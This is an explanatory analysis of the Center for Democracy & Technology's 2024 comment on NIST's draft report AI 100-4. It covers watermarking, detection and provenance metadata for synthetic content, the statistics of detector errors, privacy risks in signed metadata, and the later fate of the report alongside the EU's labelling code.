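# The Center for Democracy & Technology's comments on NIST's synthetic content report, AI 100-4

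## What NIST drafted and what CDT asked for

On 31 May 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works for civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age, commented on a draft report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had released the draft, AI 100-4, for public comment a month earlier. The draft covers ways to label and detect synthetic content, which means images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI systems, have generated or significantly altered. In its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), CDT praised the draft and made three requests for the final version.

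CDT first asked NIST to set out a path toward a multi-stakeholder process, meaning standing consultation among those who would implement labelling and those it would affect. CDT's list of participants included companies that build or deploy generative AI, social media services, search providers, app stores, open source platforms, technologists, researchers, civil society groups and users. NIST had reviewed the benefits and risks of each technique separately. CDT wanted it also to consider what labelling would look like across many platforms at once, and to point to places where the parties could work that out.

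CDT counted eight passages in which NIST called for further research. It also asked NIST to name the companies that should give independent researchers the data to do that research.

NIST had covered child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), which are intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, in a single chapter. CDT's last request was that NIST treat them separately, because a measure that suits one can be wrong for the other.

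### The assignment from the White House

NIST wrote the draft because of a presidential order. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Section 4.5(a), printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to send a report to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and to the president's national security adviser. The Secretary was to identify existing standards, tools, methods and practices, along with the prospects for new science-backed ones, under six heads:

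- authenticating content and tracking its provenance, meaning its origin and the history of changes to it
- labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks
- detecting synthetic content
- preventing generative AI from producing CSAM, or NCII of real people
- testing the software that does these jobs
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

Within 180 days of submitting the report, the Commerce Department was to develop guidance on authentication and detection. OMB then had another 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish. The council in charge of federal procurement rules was to consider amending those rules. The report was a technical survey with no legal force, but through these steps it could have shaped what agencies publish and what vendors sell to them. Section 4.5 did not require social media companies to label anything.

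NIST issued a public request for information in December 2023. It posted the draft report on 29 April 2024, together with three other drafts written under the same order. NIST (2024) set a comment deadline of 2 June in a formal notice on 7 May, and CDT filed two days before the deadline. NIST lists nearly fifty submissions, including comments from Adobe, Intel, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the child-protection group Thorn, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a specification for signed records of a file's origin.

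The draft of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) opens with a list of points on which the agency especially wanted comment. Most are technical: whether the survey covered the field, the current state of watermarking, testing methods, and possible new standards. NIST also asked whether its discussion of open issues adequately addressed social as well as technical concerns, and requested measures against synthetic CSAM and NCII beyond those it had described. CDT responded directly to that last request with its suggestions on sexual imagery.

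CDT's requests about coordination and research data fit the draft's scope less well. NIST had warned in the draft that it was concentrating on technical approaches and might be leaving out educational, regulatory and market-based ones. With these requests, CDT was asking NIST to name institutions and say what they should do.

The 240 days ran out in late June 2024, before the detailed report was ready. Under the original plan, described in NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, the public draft would inform the Secretary of Commerce's report. By October, according to NIST's one-page summary *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), the agency had prepared a memo on the subject from the Secretary to the White House and was still finalising the longer document. It had released the final versions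 of the three companion drafts in July. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that the final report on synthetic content came out on 20 November 2024.

The US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, announced the report's release. An international network of such institutes met for the first time that day, in San Francisco, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm that summarised the report for its clients. The firm describes compliance as voluntary but expects the report to influence what industry regards as good practice.

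NIST calls the report an overview of technical approaches, and it imposes no duties or penalties on the companies whose products it covers. Even if NIST had adopted all of CDT's suggestions, a platform could have ignored the advice to share data with researchers without breaking any rule.

### One image, from generator to feed

The easiest way to tell the report's techniques apart is to follow a single picture. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street, downloads the result and posts it on social media. The final version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) divides this process into creation, publication and consumption, and different people can act at each stage.

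The company behind the generator can put a **watermark** into the picture when generating it. A watermark is information carried by the content itself, in this case by the pixels. People can perceive an overt watermark, such as an icon in the corner. A covert watermark alters the pixels in a way that only a detector can read. It may show only that a particular system made the picture, or it may also include information such as a timestamp, an identifier or ownership details.

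The company can also attach **provenance metadata**, a record of where the file came from and what has happened to it since. The record accompanies the file or is stored in an outside repository that the file links to, and adding it doesn't change the pixels. If the metadata is cryptographically signed, a recipient can check which key signed it and whether anyone has changed it since, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer told the truth.

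Next the user uploads the picture, and the metadata may be lost. NIST suggests using both methods on the same image because a robust covert watermark is unlikely to disappear as the image moves between platforms, while signed metadata can provide more information if it remains.

The platform may now run a **detector**, a tool that estimates whether content is synthetic. Some detectors look for a watermark or read the metadata, which works only if somebody put that information there. Others search the picture for traces that generation leaves behind, such as irregularities in the pixels. These don't need cooperation from the generator's developer, but their classification can be wrong. Human reviewers sometimes check the result. In the draft, NIST warned that the public may find the output of detection tools hard to interpret, and said it thought the tools were better suited to analysts, platforms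 and specialised civil society groups.

A person scrolling through a feed learns of all this only if somebody displays a **visible label**, such as a tag on the picture or a line of text disclosing the use of AI. NIST classes content labels and visible watermarks as direct disclosure because the audience can see them unaided. It classes covert watermarks and embedded metadata as indirect disclosure because software has to find and interpret them before a person can benefit.

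If the user instead posted a genuine photograph of a flood from five years ago and claimed that it was taken this morning, every tool might correctly identify it as a real photograph from a real camera, and the post would still mislead. Better engineering would not remove this limit. NIST acknowledged in the draft that someone can take legitimate content out of context, and that technical signs of authenticity may then lead people to trust it when they should not.

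Several parties also handle the picture of the flooded street. The developer decides whether to mark it, the user may crop or edit it, and the platform chooses whether to keep the metadata, whether to run a detector and what to show its users. A watermark does not help the viewer if the platform cannot read it. CDT therefore asked for a multi-stakeholder process. It argued that no single party could implement any one of the techniques effectively, and that the tools had to be interoperable across platforms and understandable to the users they were meant to help.

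### CDT's verdict on the draft

CDT called the draft "nuanced and thorough" and expected it to help government, industry and civil society plan their responses. It agreed with NIST that none of the techniques is a comprehensive solution. The two organisations disagreed little about the facts, and CDT's account of how the tools perform relies mostly on NIST's own findings, citing the draft and only occasionally an outside source.

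NIST and CDT drew different conclusions from the weaknesses of individual techniques. CDT expected the weaknesses NIST had catalogued to compound once many companies used many tools at the same time, with more authentic content wrongly labelled and more synthetic content missed. The worry is reasonable, but CDT inferred it from the limitations of individual techniques and cited no measurement of several tools used together. NIST had recommended combining methods in high-risk settings such as election security, so that nobody would rely too heavily on one of them. Both could be right, because two checks on the same picture can correct each other if one team weighs the results, while platforms that apply different tools without coordination may add to one another's mistakes. That possibility strengthens CDT's case for asking NIST to study the system as a whole, though it does not establish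 how large the problem would be.

CDT mostly wanted more from NIST, but it objected to one of the draft's suggestions. It had "significant concerns" about the suggestion that developers might use filters to remove previously unidentified NCII, or sexual content generally, from their training data.

Throughout the comment, CDT treated privacy and free expression as conditions on its other recommendations. It wrote that labelling and detection could reduce harm if human rights, "particularly privacy and free expression", were central. It wanted companies to open their data to researchers while protecting privacy, and the groups that share databases of known abusive images to respect both privacy and free expression.

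On free expression, CDT described how faulty tools might mark as synthetic the speech of people who do not write or speak English, and how broad filters might suppress lawful sexual, educational or artistic material.

CDT named privacy, implementation at scale and equitable outcomes as three concerns that recur in NIST's draft, but wrote much less about privacy than about the other two. It did not analyze privacy in provenance metadata in detail. It did not discuss what a record of a picture's author, place and time of creation could reveal about the person who made it, or who should be able to read such a record. CDT offered a principle for metadata but little guidance on how to apply it.

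### After the consultation

NIST posted the comments without replying to CDT or any other submitter. The final report opens with a statement that it reflects public feedback and consultations with diverse stakeholders, but the same sentence was in the April draft, before any of these comments arrived, so it is no evidence that CDT changed anything. Only comparing the two texts can help settle whether it did.

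Two months later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the report, Executive Order 14110, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). This ended the mandate for the further guidance planned in section 4.5. Three days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, updated in March 2026, marks the old order as rescinded. The report itself has stayed online. In July 2026 NIST's publication record still listed it under Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024), with its original date and no notice of revision or withdrawal. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute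 that released the report as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). NIST's list of the center's news items, which runs to late 2026, includes no new edition of the report.

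## The limits of watermarks and detectors, and the risk to free expression

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) based its free-expression argument on evidence in NIST's survey that each tool works on some kinds of content and fails on others. Covert watermarks work best on digital images, although people can still remove or alter them, and much worse on text. An image detector can be fairly accurate on pictures from one known generator but far less accurate on pictures from many. Video detectors that perform well in training do worse on the uneven footage people post, and developers have designed and tested most audio detectors in English. Citing a 2023 Guardian article, CDT added that detectors need training and test data covering different skin tones and genders to work equally well for everyone.

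CDT expected these errors to "balloon" when many companies ran such tools at the same time, and said bad actors could evade or corrupt the tools. Badly coordinated labelling could therefore harm both free expression and users' trust. CDT also saw a risk that the tools could mislabel the speech of people who do not speak English, or give them no protection at all.

CDT's prediction that errors would multiply is sound for platforms that act separately, which is the situation it wanted NIST to address. Suppose a photographer posts a genuine picture on three platforms, and each platform's detector wrongly flags 5% of authentic images. If the detectors err independently, the chance that at least one mislabels the picture is about 14%. If the platforms instead applied a label only when all three detectors agreed, the chance of a false label would fall to 1 in 8,000, but three detectors that each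 catch 90% of synthetic images would together catch only about 73%. Detectors with similar training data probably share some blind spots, so the real effects would be smaller in both directions.

### Why text is hard to watermark

Text is harder to watermark than images because changing a word may change the meaning, while a program can change the value of a pixel without anyone noticing. Text also has less room for a hidden signal, and anyone can edit it.

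*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a widely studied way around this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and picks among the likely ones. Before each pick, the watermarking software uses the preceding text to seed a random-number generator, which selects part of the vocabulary as a "green list". The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The result reads like ordinary prose but contains more green tokens than chance would produce. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

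A stricter version would let the model use only green tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that the bonus is a softer alternative. The model can still choose a token outside the green list when that token is clearly the right one, so the text loses less quality but the signal is weaker.

If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. The detector compares that expectation with the actual number, g, and divides the difference by the spread that chance would produce:

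z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 65% of the tokens in a 200-token passage are green, g is 130 and z is about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance. In a 40-token passage with the same share of green tokens, g is 26 and z is only about 1.9. This is weaker evidence of a watermark, because 3 or 4 in every hundred unmarked passages would score that high. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the passage's length, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

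Whoever runs the detector must also choose a threshold. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), which uses this scheme as a test case, expresses the threshold as a minimum count of green tokens. At a threshold of 4, a 200-token text needs 129 green tokens, or just under 65%. A 40-token post needs 33, or more than 80%. Many social media posts are 40 tokens or shorter, so a detector with a high threshold will miss many watermarked posts.

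Watermarks are also harder to detect in predictable text, because the bonus can only influence the model's choice where several tokens would do. There is only one good way to continue "1 + 1 =", an example NIST uses in the final report. Computer code leaves less freedom than prose, and the samples are often short. In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust? (2024)*, completed functions averaged around 100 tokens, and the detector caught fewer than 30% of them. Testing three functions together raised detection above 70%, with no more than 1% false positives.

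Editing weakens the signal further. In a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues measured how much of it remained after rewriting. They used a version with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. On untouched passages of 200 and 600 tokens, the AUC was above 0.999. After other language models had paraphrased the text, it stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. Volunteers who tried to remove the watermark by hand weakened it more, but the detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, even with a limit of one false positive in 100,000.

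The watermark survives rewording because people and machines tend to keep some of the original phrases, but detecting it then takes a longer text. By the formula, if rewording cuts the green share from 65% to 55%, the length needed for a z of 4 rises from about 180 tokens to 1,600, which an essay may reach but a comment under a news story will not.

### Removal and forgery

NIST's draft warned that researchers could evade or forge many covert watermarks, and its final report went much further, giving results for each medium. Researchers have removed most of the image watermarks they attacked and have proved mathematically that one broad class of image watermarks cannot be secure. For text, NIST reports that repeated paraphrasing can cut detection to 20% in passages of about 225 words, but that in practical settings paraphrasing has only a slight effect beyond about 400 words. Researchers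 have also proved that an attacker can in principle defeat any text watermark, though the proofs assume abilities that a real attacker may lack. There is much less research on audio and video watermarks. People who run a model from its source code can often turn off its watermarking.

A forger makes a detector find a system's watermark in content that the system never marked. Forgery reduced the performance of image detectors by roughly 5% to 20%, depending on the watermark. With some text watermarks, researchers produced writing that detectors attributed to the wrong model 80% of the time.

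These results support CDT's warning about evasion and corruption. Removing a watermark lets synthetic content pass as unmarked. Forging one affects free expression more directly, because a genuine photograph or statement can then look machine-made, and its author has to prove otherwise. NIST left open how much the required effort and computing power would deter attackers.

### What page 20 of the draft says

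CDT wrote that watermarking is "particularly ineffective for academic writing and non-english languages", citing page 20 of the draft. It took the unequal effect on non-English writing as evidence that text watermarks raise an equity problem. The cited passage does not support this.

On that page NIST did say that paraphrasing can weaken text watermarks. But its remark about academic and non-English writing concerned perplexity and burstiness, two measures that do not require a watermark. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. Burstiness, as NIST explained elsewhere in the draft, concerns how much sentences vary in length and structure. Some detectors treat smooth, predictable prose as a sign of machine writing, and NIST warned that these measures do not reliably show whether a human wrote a text.

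The mistake was easy to make because NIST's draft listed perplexity and burstiness alongside watermarking as ways to track the provenance of text. Eleven pages earlier, the draft also described them as statistical properties that a watermark might alter. In the final report, NIST moved both to the part on detection and described them as cues that a detector can look for in unmarked text.

Watermark detectors and perplexity detectors fail in different ways. A green-list watermark detector compares a text with randomly chosen lists unrelated to the author's style. Unmarked writing should therefore match the green list at about the chance rate whether or not the author is a native speaker, although heavy repetition can distort the count. When the watermark is weak, the usual error is a failure to detect machine-written text. A perplexity detector relies on the style itself, so it can wrongly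 flag a person's writing as machine-written if it is plain or formulaic.

CDT's concern about equity is therefore justified, but it applies mainly to detectors that judge style. It can even count in favour of watermarks, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited false positives against non-native speakers as one reason to prefer watermarking. However, a watermark identifies only text from developers who chose to add it, so a teacher or platform that wants to check everything will be tempted to use a detector that judges style.

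In the final report, NIST added stronger evidence for CDT's underlying point, citing studies that found detectors are more likely to flag English writing as machine-made if its author is a non-native speaker. One likely reason is that people use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary when writing in a second language. For other languages, NIST says that developers have built few detectors and that better datasets are needed.

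### How accurate the detectors were

The final report gives figures for each medium, most of them from studies published in 2022 and 2023.

| Medium | Results that NIST reported | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 61–70% accuracy in a 2023 paper; 50–62% in a 2022 paper | Tests across different image generators |
| Video | 62–99% accuracy | A 2023 survey of many methods and datasets |
| Audio | 50% to well above 90% accuracy | Results as of September 2024 |
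| Text | Little better than chance on short samples; AUC of about 0.9 on longer ones | Longer samples of about 750 words |

Accuracy here is the share of items the detector classified correctly. Guessing would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, so the worst image results were no better than guessing.

The April draft already included both sets of image figures, so CDT could have used them. In that draft, NIST also gave a somewhat better range, 52–76%, for uncompressed images at their original size. NIST left that range out of the final report, added dates for the remaining studies, and explained that tests across generators are more realistic because a person checking a picture often doesn't know which program made it.

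All these results predate the generators in use in late 2026, so they do not give error rates for current tools. They do illustrate that detectors perform best on output from the generators they trained on. Higher scores on familiar tests would not remove this weakness, because developers keep releasing new generators, a problem NIST called a cat-and-mouse game.

Human reviewers are not a reliable remedy. In one 2023 study that NIST cites, experienced chatbot users correctly identified whether answers were AI-generated between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. Another 2023 study found that people did no better than chance at identifying AI-generated text, and a 2024 study found much the same for images, audio and video.

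### Why a good detector can still be wrong about most of what it flags

Even a detector with much better scores can mislabel a lot of authentic speech if most of what it checks is authentic. In a hypothetical example, a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 5% are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 45,000 synthetic posts and 47,500 authentic ones.

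- Of the 50,000 synthetic posts, it correctly flags 45,000.
- Of the 950,000 authentic posts, it wrongly flags 47,500.

The detector classified almost 95% of all posts correctly, yet more than half of the posts it flagged are authentic. This result depends heavily on how common synthetic posts are. If they made up half of the total, the same detector would correctly flag 450,000 posts and wrongly flag only 25,000. Customers therefore learn very little from a detector's advertised accuracy unless the company also says what mix of content the detector will process.

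The example also illustrates CDT's concern about particular groups. Suppose a tenth of the authentic posts come from people whose writing the detector wrongly flags 20% of the time, while the rate for everyone else stays at 5%. Wrong flags rise to 61,750, and 19,000 of them, or 31%, fall on that group. An average error rate would hide this, so a fair test has to report results for each group.

In its final chapter on testing, NIST noted that common scores balance missed synthetic content against false alarms, although wrongly calling a person's work AI-generated can seriously damage their reputation. Some researchers therefore first fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and then report how much synthetic content the detector still catches. In the invented example, that limit would reduce the wrong flags from 47,500 to 95. If the detector then caught only 40% of synthetic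 posts, it would flag 20,000 correctly and miss 30,000. That is probably the better trade-off for a platform that puts public labels on people's speech. An investigator who checks every result by hand might accept more false alarms to catch more synthetic posts.

NIST reported in the draft that schools had wrongly accused some students of cheating because of false positives from text detectors. In the final report, it used the same cases to argue that labels should show how uncertain a result is.

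A mistaken label on social media usually harms a person less than an accusation of cheating, and it leaves the post online, but the person can still lose an audience. In research that NIST describes, people trusted even honest media less when its provenance information appeared incomplete or falsified than when they saw none. CDT did not say what platforms might do with posts after labelling them. The threat to expression would be much greater if platforms also hid or removed the posts.

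### Who bears the errors

In the draft's chapter on harms, NIST wrote that synthetic content can disproportionately affect people who face discrimination because of gender, race, ethnicity or other factors. NIST dropped that sentence from the final report, and the body of the report has no equivalent. It kept a narrower statement that fake intimate images disproportionately target women.

The final report also dropped two warnings. NIST had said that audio detectors covering few languages could widen disparities in regions such as the Global South, especially around elections. The final report still says that such detectors may work less well outside English, but it doesn't say who would be harmed. NIST had also warned that if platforms labelled posts as AI-generated, others might discriminate against people with disabilities or limited language skills who regularly use generative AI to write.

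That last warning concerns a harm that CDT's argument about errors does not cover. If a person with a disability writes a post with an AI tool and the platform labels it as AI-generated, the label is correct, but readers may still dismiss what the person has to say. A more accurate detector would make this happen more often.

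## Privacy in provenance metadata, coordination, and data for researchers

Other groups that commented on the draft supplied much of the privacy detail that CDT left out. The path of a signed photograph from the camera to a social media platform shows the risk most clearly.

### From the camera to the platform

Suppose a woman photographs police at a demonstration with a camera that signs its pictures. The camera records the time, the place and its own model. It then computes a signature from the picture and this record, using a private key, which is a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

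When she crops the picture, the old signature no longer matches the file, so the editing program records the crop and signs the new version. C2PA's specification for signed records also lets each version link to the one it came from. An image generator can record which system made a synthetic picture and when, as a camera does for a photograph. NIST gives the example of Adobe, which uses C2PA in its Firefly generator.

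C2PA relies on certificates to connect a key with a name. A certificate authority confirms who owns the key, and the software that checks the file keeps a list of trusted authorities. A picture can be signed with the camera's key or the photographer's. The photographer's signature may give viewers more reason to trust the picture, but it puts her identity in the file. Even the camera's signature is not fully anonymous if every camera has its own key, because anyone could then tell that two pictures came from the same camera.

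Finally she uploads the picture. Many platforms then remove at least some of the metadata, often to protect users' privacy. If somebody removes the whole record, a signature cannot reveal the removal, because the file looks like any other file without metadata.

Removing the metadata may not be final either, because C2PA allows an outside repository to hold a copy of the record. Software can find that copy by computing a fingerprint of the picture or by reading an identifier hidden in a watermark. A platform might delete the photographer's location from her picture, but a stranger could still look it up in the repository. According to NIST, such repositories were not yet widespread in late 2024, so this risk would grow as provenance systems became more complete.

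### What the record can give away

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US research group, described the danger in the most detail in its comment on the draft. It warned that metadata could include personal identifiers, the places a person had visited, and biometric data such as face prints or iris scans. It was also concerned that job applications, immigration forms and medical scans, as well as photographs, could carry a record of exactly when and where somebody created or changed them.

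The group also cited an analysis by WITNESS, an organisation that trains people to use media in defence of human rights. WITNESS found that governments could use C2PA to enforce laws that make journalists identify themselves, or to demand more information about what people post. WITNESS was forecasting possible misuse rather than reporting actual cases, but the photographer at the demonstration would have good reason to take the risk seriously.

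The Future of Privacy Forum's *NIST AI 100-4, Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) argued that provenance records can reveal personal information to people its owner never meant to share it with. It argued that they can also protect privacy, because an organisation can use them to check who has handled personal data and whether they respected the owner's preferences. That benefit is most plausible where the organisation controls who may read the records, and it does little for someone posting a picture on a public feed.

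The World Privacy Forum pointed to a conflict in the draft between labelling, which works better if platforms keep metadata, and privacy, which often requires them to delete it. The conflict is sharper for genuine content than for synthetic content. A platform can label a generated picture knowing only that an AI system made it. But to convince viewers that a photograph of a demonstration is genuine and recent, the photographer may need to disclose the time, the place and perhaps her name, which are the details most likely to endanger her.

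Platforms could keep a statement about the use of AI and discard location data. C2PA allows tools and users to redact some metadata. Disclosing the use of AI also doesn't require identifying people. The BBC, for example, used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity, and told viewers so in narration and captions.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, media organisations and civil society groups, asked NIST to analyse privacy separately for each type of metadata, which could have helped platforms decide what to keep. NIST instead left the draft's table of metadata types out of the final report's main text and listed what is worth recording, and in which contexts, as a subject for research.

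### How NIST's treatment of privacy changed

In the draft, NIST discussed privacy under one short heading in the part on metadata. The final report has separate privacy sections for metadata and watermarks.

| Issue | Draft, April 2024 | Final report, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Recommends that users opt in to metadata recording | Notes that C2PA recommends this too, but that such recommendations are not enforceable |
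| Covert watermarks | No separate privacy discussion | Warns that they may carry sensitive data without the user's knowledge |
| Copies in several systems | Asks those who host metadata to prevent leaks | Adds that people have more control if they can delete their metadata everywhere |
| Looking up a file's history | No warning | Warns that others can track these lookups |
| Most serious harm | Stresses the risk to vulnerable populations | Drops that phrase and warns of human rights abuses in extreme cases |

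The most important change concerns consent. In the draft, NIST had already warned that malicious companies might promote metadata as transparency while giving users no choice about it. In the final report, it also acknowledged that an opt-in rule in a voluntary specification restrains only the toolmakers who choose to follow it. The World Privacy Forum had called opt-in extremely difficult to apply to metadata, partly because the data keeps moving to new recipients and across borders. It wanted technical limits on later use and thought legal limits might be necessary too. NIST did not propose legislation, but referred readers to existing guidelines for internet protocols, which advise designers to collect less data, secure it and involve users in decisions about it.

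NIST noted that if provenance data becomes widespread, people may treat its absence as a signal. The photographer could then protect herself by recording nothing, but viewers might doubt her picture. Neither NIST nor CDT connected this point with consent, although it means that people who are formally free to opt out could still be penalized for doing so.

According to the new section on watermarks, a covert watermark could hold an account number that the user may not know is there. Watermarks are useful for labelling because they are durable, but this also makes any personal data inside them harder to remove.

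The Future of Privacy Forum had raised this risk in its comment, citing privacy principles for digital watermarking that CDT published in 2008. CDT did not mention those principles in its own comment.

Metadata can put people who check a file at risk when it points to a web address for further information, because whoever runs that address can log each request. A reporter who tries to verify a leaked picture might alert the organisation it came from.

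At least one of the additions almost certainly came from the consultation. The World Privacy Forum wrote that copying metadata between systems would create "multiple windows for legitimate or illegitimate access, sharing and exposure". NIST's final report refers to "many windows for legitimate and illegitimate access, sharing, and exposure". The passage on deleting metadata also resembles a point from the Future of Privacy Forum, but the wording is less distinctive. The additions on this subject show no similar overlap with CDT's comment.

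Neither of NIST's new privacy sections mentions biometric data, although the World Privacy Forum had called its absence from the draft an oversight. The Forum had also warned that if AI services store all their past outputs so that they can recognise them later, this could expose every user's earlier text. NIST said in a footnote that nobody had yet studied this method extensively, including its effects on privacy, and left it to future work.

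### The request for a standing process

The coordination that CDT asked for would have to settle some hard choices about tools and labels.

Many watermarks need their own detector. If ten developers each keep their detector private, and twenty platforms want to check for all ten watermarks, the companies need 200 separate arrangements. A public method would let anyone build a detector, but it would also help attackers forge the watermark or keep altering a picture until the detector missed it. NIST described this trade-off and called for research into watermarks that combine the reach of public methods with the security of private ones. Until someone invents them, companies have to decide how much security to give up for interoperability, and that decision also affects the people who bear the resulting errors.

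NIST reported in the final version that too much information on a label confuses users and too little leaves them without context. It found limited consensus among industry, civil society and academics about good label design, and said that creators and distributors still had to work out how to share the job of labelling. A label may describe how someone made a picture ("AI-generated") or warn about its effect ("manipulated" or "deceptive"). Partnership on AI had asked for comparisons between labels and other aids, such as the notes that users of some platforms add to misleading posts.

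NIST would probably reply to CDT that its assignment was a technical survey. In the final report, NIST added a category for normative, educational, regulatory and market-based approaches to its main diagram, but called them generally out of scope. In the same passage, it said that technical methods affect society only through the people and organisations that adopt or interact with them, and may need accompanying efforts aimed at those people and institutions.

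This is a good reason for NIST not to design a regulator, but a weaker one for not naming a forum, which is all that CDT requested. NIST described organisations such as C2PA elsewhere in the report, and it had already assembled a large group of outside participants, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The World Privacy Forum discussed the consortium in its comment and urged NIST to make sure the consortium's work followed the codes of conduct of established standards bodies. The main text of the final report does not mention the consortium.

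A process for coordination would most naturally appear in sections 6 and 7 of the final report. In section 6, which covers the stages of an AI system's life, NIST encourages developers to collect feedback from varied users, especially about false positives and missed synthetic content, and suggests sharing test results with developers, civil society and users. In section 7, NIST says that adoption will depend on collaboration "across the content value chain" and will probably need global standards. It names no convener, membership or timetable. The draft contained much the same advice. Near the start of the final report, NIST added a sentence saying that many techniques work better when adoption is widespread and coordinated. This is consistent with CDT's premise, but NIST does not act on it.

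CDT's proposal called for "meaningful and accountable" engagement but did not say who would convene the parties, how they would settle disagreements or what would happen if a large platform stayed away. The World Privacy Forum was more specific about companies' power, objecting to their writing informal standards that would later govern them. It also did not want those standards to become a ready-made basis for formal ones.

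That objection is relevant to C2PA, although the World Privacy Forum did not name C2PA when making it. The coalition is industry-led and, according to NIST, was seeking to make its specification an international standard through the International Organization for Standardization. NIST reported that C2PA had been evaluated mainly by its own study of possible harms, and recommended further analysis because some outside experts had concerns about security and complexity. The World Privacy Forum praised C2PA for publishing that study. The standard also affects freelance photographers and eyewitnesses, who NIST thought were less likely to have the knowledge, tools and certificates to sign their work. If large publishers sign everything and eyewitnesses cannot, eyewitness footage may come to look less reliable.

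### Europe's labelling code

The European Union has since gone further than NIST could by imposing legal duties through its AI Act, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final code on 10 June 2026 and said the Act's transparency duties would apply from 2 August. These duties cover companies that provide or use generative AI systems. According to CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice*, the Act requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated or AI-altered text about matters of public interest. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

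Reports differ on the start date of the duties. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, also gave 2 August, but BriefTea's short news item *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gave 2 December for the duty to mark AI output. Some marking duties may therefore have begun later than the labelling duties.

The EU's process is a useful comparison with CDT's request. Six independent experts developed the code with input from others, according to CEPIS. Companies can decline to follow the code but must still comply with the law. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance with Article 50, which contains the transparency duties. This gives companies a reason to take part that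 they never had with NIST's advice, particularly after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

The European process only partly matches what CDT had in mind. Its experts were drafting a document, which they finished, while CDT wanted continuing consultation because it expected the technology and the methods of evasion to keep changing.

### Who should supply the data

CDT counted eight calls for research, on subjects such as how watermarks affect the public's view of content, how adversaries abuse the techniques, and whether labelling and detection reduce the harm of abusive sexual images. CDT accepted that companies could do useful research, but argued that independent studies would produce results that were the most reliable and the easiest to apply elsewhere. Researchers would need data about AI systems, the services where people share content, and the labelling and detection tools.

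CDT argued that researchers' access to platform data was getting worse. Meta was shutting down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to study online harms, and other platforms were restricting tools for tracing how content spreads. CDT said the loss of such tools had already hampered research on networks that trade child sexual abuse material.

On AI developers, CDT cited a letter from more than 300 AI researchers about a safe harbour, or protection for people who test systems in good faith. The signatories said companies had suspended such researchers' accounts and threatened legal action. CDT added that AI companies disclosed even less about how people used their products.

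CDT found more hopeful evidence in the EU, where Article 40 of the Digital Services Act sets requirements for giving researchers access to data so that society can better understand how platforms influence daily life. CDT thought researchers might also be able to use the resulting programmes for projects outside the EU. However, CDT described Article 40 as covering online platforms, and it cited no equivalent duty for developers of AI models.

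The evidence supports CDT's claim that access was a problem, but researchers can answer some of the questions on NIST's list without company data. A psychologist, for example, can show volunteers the same picture with and without a label and measure whether they trust it. Others are impossible to answer from outside. In the final report, NIST asked how often ordinary and malicious users try to remove or forge watermarks, and how often they succeed. Developers and platforms hold most of the records that could show this. NIST also said that little public information exists about how developers train the filters that block harmful images, or what those filters block.

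Companies have reasonable objections to giving researchers access to everything. Posts and prompts can reveal a person's health, politics or sexuality, and every copy given to a researcher could leak. Secrecy can also protect detection tools. NIST warned that a detector may be easier to defeat if attackers can query it without limit.

These objections justify conditions on access more than refusal. A platform could publish error rates by language, or the number of labels users successfully challenged, without releasing anyone's posts. It could also let approved researchers test a detector with a fixed number of queries. CDT's recommendation allowed such limits because it required protection for privacy and human rights.

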